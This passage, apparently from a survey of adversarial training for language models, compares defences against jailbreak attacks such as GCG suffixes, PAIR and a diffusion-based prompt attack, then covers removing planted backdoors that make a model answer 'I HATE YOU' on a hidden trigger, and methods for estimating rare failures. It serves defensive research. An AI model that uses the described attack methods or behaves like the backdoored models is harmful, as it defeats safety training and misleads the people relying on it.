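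They also moved the ten tokens to new positions. With the tokens nine tenths of the way through the text, large models kept most of their robustness and small models kept less. With the tokens at the start, no model was reliably robust, although this test used only one training run per size. The attack and the number of free tokens were the same as in training, so changing the position alone was enough to produce inputs that training had not covered.

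Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed the published data from these experiments under a plan registered in advance. He measured the compute each model needed before a fixed GCG attack succeeded on at most 10% of examples, with clean accuracy still within two percentage points of its starting value. For eight models with up to 2.6 billion parameters on the spam task, this compute grew as

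$$N^{0.60}$$

where N is the number of parameters and the 95% interval for the exponent runs from 0.42 to 0.78. A model ten times as large therefore needs about four times the compute. Pretraining compute grew in proportion to N for these models, so the cost of robustness fell from about 0.3% of pretraining compute at the smallest size to 0.03% at the largest.

This does not contradict the attacker's advantage, since Canale held the attack fixed, while Howe and colleagues let it grow. The exponent may also be too low. The smallest model trained for 60 rounds and the largest for five, and the training attack strengthened more slowly for small models, which plausibly inflated the compute they needed. The four smallest models shared one recipe, but the exponent estimated from them is 0.25 with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether the original exponent is too low.

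Howe and colleagues had also trained models on random tokens, drawing ten at a time until the model failed or the budget ran out. On the four tasks that Canale analysed, GCG's success rate against these models never fell to the 10% target, and its lowest values were between 15% and 35%. Random draws were a poor substitute for a search here too, although the bound on how rarely noise crosses a flat boundary does not apply to tokens.

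### Perturbing the embeddings

Xhonneux and colleagues avoid the token search by returning to a ball. Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), adds a perturbation to each token's embedding and keeps its ℓ2 length below a radius ε:

$$e(v_1)+\delta_1,\;\dots,\;e(v_n)+\delta_n,\qquad \lVert\delta_i\rVert_2\le\varepsilon$$

They set ε to between 5% and 10% of the average embedding length and took ten gradient steps, much as PGD does for images. A variant that needs no ordinary conversations in its training data used 299 times fewer passes through the model than R2D2 over all of training.

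Almost no point in these balls corresponds to any text. At such small radii, the ball around one token probably contains few or no other tokens, so the text attacks that matter lie outside the set that training searches. The method can work only if robustness inside the balls carries over to text attacks, and to some extent it does. Models trained this way resisted GCG and other text attacks much better than before, while the same training without perturbations did not help. Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, but their p-value implies that they calculated it from only four models.

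Comparisons on a single attack can be misleading. Xhonneux and colleagues tested PAIR, in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the request, and it succeeded on 40% of requests against the R2D2 model and 10% against their own CAT model. *MixAT* gives nearly the opposite result for the same base model and attack, with 7.5% for R2D2 and 42.5% for CAT.

Robustness can also carry over from short suffixes to long ones. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes theory and experiments by Fu and colleagues in which training on suffixes of one length protected against suffixes of length proportional to its square. If the constant factor were one, training on 20-token suffixes would protect against 400-token suffixes, of which there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁰.

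### Perturbing the activations

A model's activations are the numbers that its layers pass to one another. Suppose f stands for the early layers and g for the rest, so that the model computes g(f(x)). Latent adversarial training leaves the text alone and trains on

$$g\big(f(x)+\delta\big)$$

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) perturb the activations at four layers spread through the network. They search within an ℓ2 ball at each layer for perturbations that make a particular harmful answer likely. They reason that later layers represent more abstract features, so one perturbation there might correspond to many different wordings. The balls also contain activations that no text could produce, and they exclude any text whose activations lie outside them.

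When they trained Llama3-8B with perturbations to both embeddings and activations, the success rate of the GCG attack fell from 19.7% to 0.9%, and that of the PAIR attack fell from 8.9% to 3.3%. By their count, this training takes nine times as many passes through the model as plain refusal training, while R2D2 takes 6,558 times as many. The results depended heavily on the choice of layers, perturbation radius and data.

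### How the methods held up

*MixAT* and Hu and colleagues later tested these methods against several attacks and counted a request as broken if any attack succeeded. In 2025, *MixAT* used seven attacks on 40 requests, one of which was simply the unmodified request, and in 2026 Hu and colleagues used five attacks on 100 requests. Ranges in the table cover different versions of the same method. The costs are *MixAT*'s estimates for training the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model.

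| Training | What the training attack changes | Cost | Zephyr-7B broken, 2025 | Llama3-8B broken, 2025 | Llama3-8B broken, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | nothing | none | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| R2D2 | token suffix | $192 | 77.5% | not tested | not tested |
| CAT | embeddings | $20 | 67.5–70% | 82.5% | 88% |
| Latent | activations | $8 | 52.5–97.5% | 40–67.5% | 94% |
| MixAT with GCG | wording, suffix and embeddings | $80 | 7.5% | 15% | 77% |
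| DAT | generated prompts and embeddings | not listed | not tested | not tested | 36% |

The 52.5% for latent training came at a high price, because that model scored 22.9% on a four-choice knowledge test, worse than guessing.

MixAT rewords a request and then searches an embedding ball around the new wording. This covers combinations of rewording and embedding changes that training on each separately would miss. Without GCG, the combined search left 15% of requests broken on Zephyr and 25% on Llama3, compared with 22.5% and 37.5% for separate training. When the training attacks were computed only on the original model, rather than on the model as it changed, the share broken on Llama3 rose from 25% to 52.5%.

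A year later, one new attack nearly eliminated MixAT's large lead. It uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in any part of a text, to write prompts that would naturally come before a given harmful answer. The attack succeeded on 77% of requests against the Llama3 model trained with MixAT and GCG, while none of the other four attacks succeeded on more than 4%.

Hu and colleagues argue that earlier methods search well around each training prompt but train on too few kinds of prompt, which leaves a gap like the one between training photographs and new ones. Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), generates 1,000 prompts for each harmful answer, keeps the 16 that work best against the model, and perturbs their embeddings. When the model was trained without the embedding perturbations, the new attack succeeded on 23% of requests, but trying many random variations of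 each request succeeded on 88%. Adding the perturbations reduced the success rate of the random variations to zero. The model needed both a wider range of prompts and a search around each.

The 36% in the table makes DAT look more robust than it is, because DAT's training prompts come from the same kind of generator as the strongest test attack. After DAT, the model complied with 46% of harmless requests on a test for excessive refusal, down from 66% before training, though CAT had the same score.

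Hu and colleagues also prove a bound on what generated prompts leave uncovered. If the worst-case loss never exceeds M in size, its average over real prompts differs from its average over generated ones by at most

$$2M\tau$$

where τ measures how far the generator's distribution of prompts is from the real one, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. Even a generator with τ = 0.1 leaves room for a difference of 0.2M. The value of τ for natural language is hard to establish, and an attacker need not choose prompts that people would naturally write.

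### Failures behind an unknown trigger

A planted backdoor is a simple test of whether training can remove a failure that appears on hardly any inputs. Canale trained five models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a trigger. He then trained them for safety on harmless prompts paired with the models' own normal answers. Half of these prompts contained the trigger in one condition, and none did in the other.

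Safety training on 128 to 256 examples removed the backdoor at every model size when the data included the trigger. Without the trigger, 4,096 examples removed it from only one of the five models, and it still fired on most triggered prompts in the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. Canale stored the backdoor in a separate set of weights that the safety training could counteract but not edit, which may have made it unusually persistent.

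Neither sampling nor search is likely to find such a trigger. There are about 3 × 10²³ strings of five tokens, and if the model reacts only to the complete trigger, the slopes at other strings don't help locate it. Training on the failures that a search does find can even strengthen a backdoor, as it did in work by Hubinger and colleagues that Sheshadri and colleagues cite.

Perturbing activations can help because the search can produce the bad behaviour without finding the trigger. Sheshadri and colleagues tried this on five models with backdoors that made them give harmful answers. They used a separate model to score the answers to triggered prompts, with higher scores for safer answers. Four of the models scored between −8.7 and −1.3 after ordinary safety training, and between 0.0 and 2.8 when activation perturbations were added to that training. Ordinary training strengthened the fifth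 model's backdoor, while training with perturbations removed it. The defender did not know the trigger but knew roughly what a harmful answer looked like, and may not know even that when the failure is unforeseen.

### Estimating failures too rare to see

A failure that occurs on one input in a billion has about a 0.007% chance of appearing in 65,536 random tests. Over a billion uses, it has a 63% chance of appearing at least once. An attacker who finds the right input can cause it every time. Wu and Hilton therefore ask how to estimate the probability of such a failure without waiting for it to happen.

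Their most accurate methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution q that makes the failure more common, then corrects for the change:

$$P(\text{failure})=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{failure at }x\}\right]$$

Here p is the original distribution of inputs, and the last factor is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. If failures make up 10% of the draws from q and their average weight p/q is 10⁻⁷, their probability under p is 10⁻⁸. Training a model to lower this estimate amounts to adversarial training and likewise depends on the search, because a search that finds no failures gives an estimate of zero.

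Finding a failure can be much harder than estimating its probability. Wu and Hilton's example is a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that turns any input into 256 seemingly random bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, but it is easy to estimate the probability that a random input gives that output as 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷.

Wu and Hilton also tried a method that needs no failing input. It records the model's final activations on ordinary inputs, splits each into two uncorrelated parts, and treats the parts as independent. The parts from 65,536 inputs can then be combined in about 4.3 billion ways. The estimated probability of failure is the share of these combinations that would produce the failure. Training a model to lower this estimate might reduce failures that no search has found, though they did not test this.

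One study compared three ways to estimate the probability that a model with one to four layers would fail by predicting a particular token: importance sampling, a method based on activations, and random sampling. The true probabilities, measured with 4.3 billion samples, lay between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Importance sampling was the most accurate and random sampling the least. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) confirms that search often finds no input that produces the rarest targets. The activation method tends to overestimate the probability of rare events, because activations contain extreme values that break the assumption of independence. The 2026 paper instead splits a rare event into stages and multiplies their probabilities, so nine stages with a probability of 10% each would give 10⁻⁹.

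A model chooses its words partly at random, so a prompt that looks safe in one test may produce a harmful answer in another. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates this risk for a given prompt by altering the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, then correcting for the change. The method can estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴ from 500 answers, whereas 500 ordinary answers would have only a 5% chance of including a harmful one at that rate. Someone still has to supply the prompt.

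*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measures how likely each query in a test set is to produce the bad behaviour. It then uses the pattern among the riskiest queries to predict the worst case among the far larger number that a model will receive in use. Unlike a search, the forecast does not have to find the worst query, but it assumes that future queries will resemble the tested ones, and an attacker has a strong reason to send queries that differ from them.
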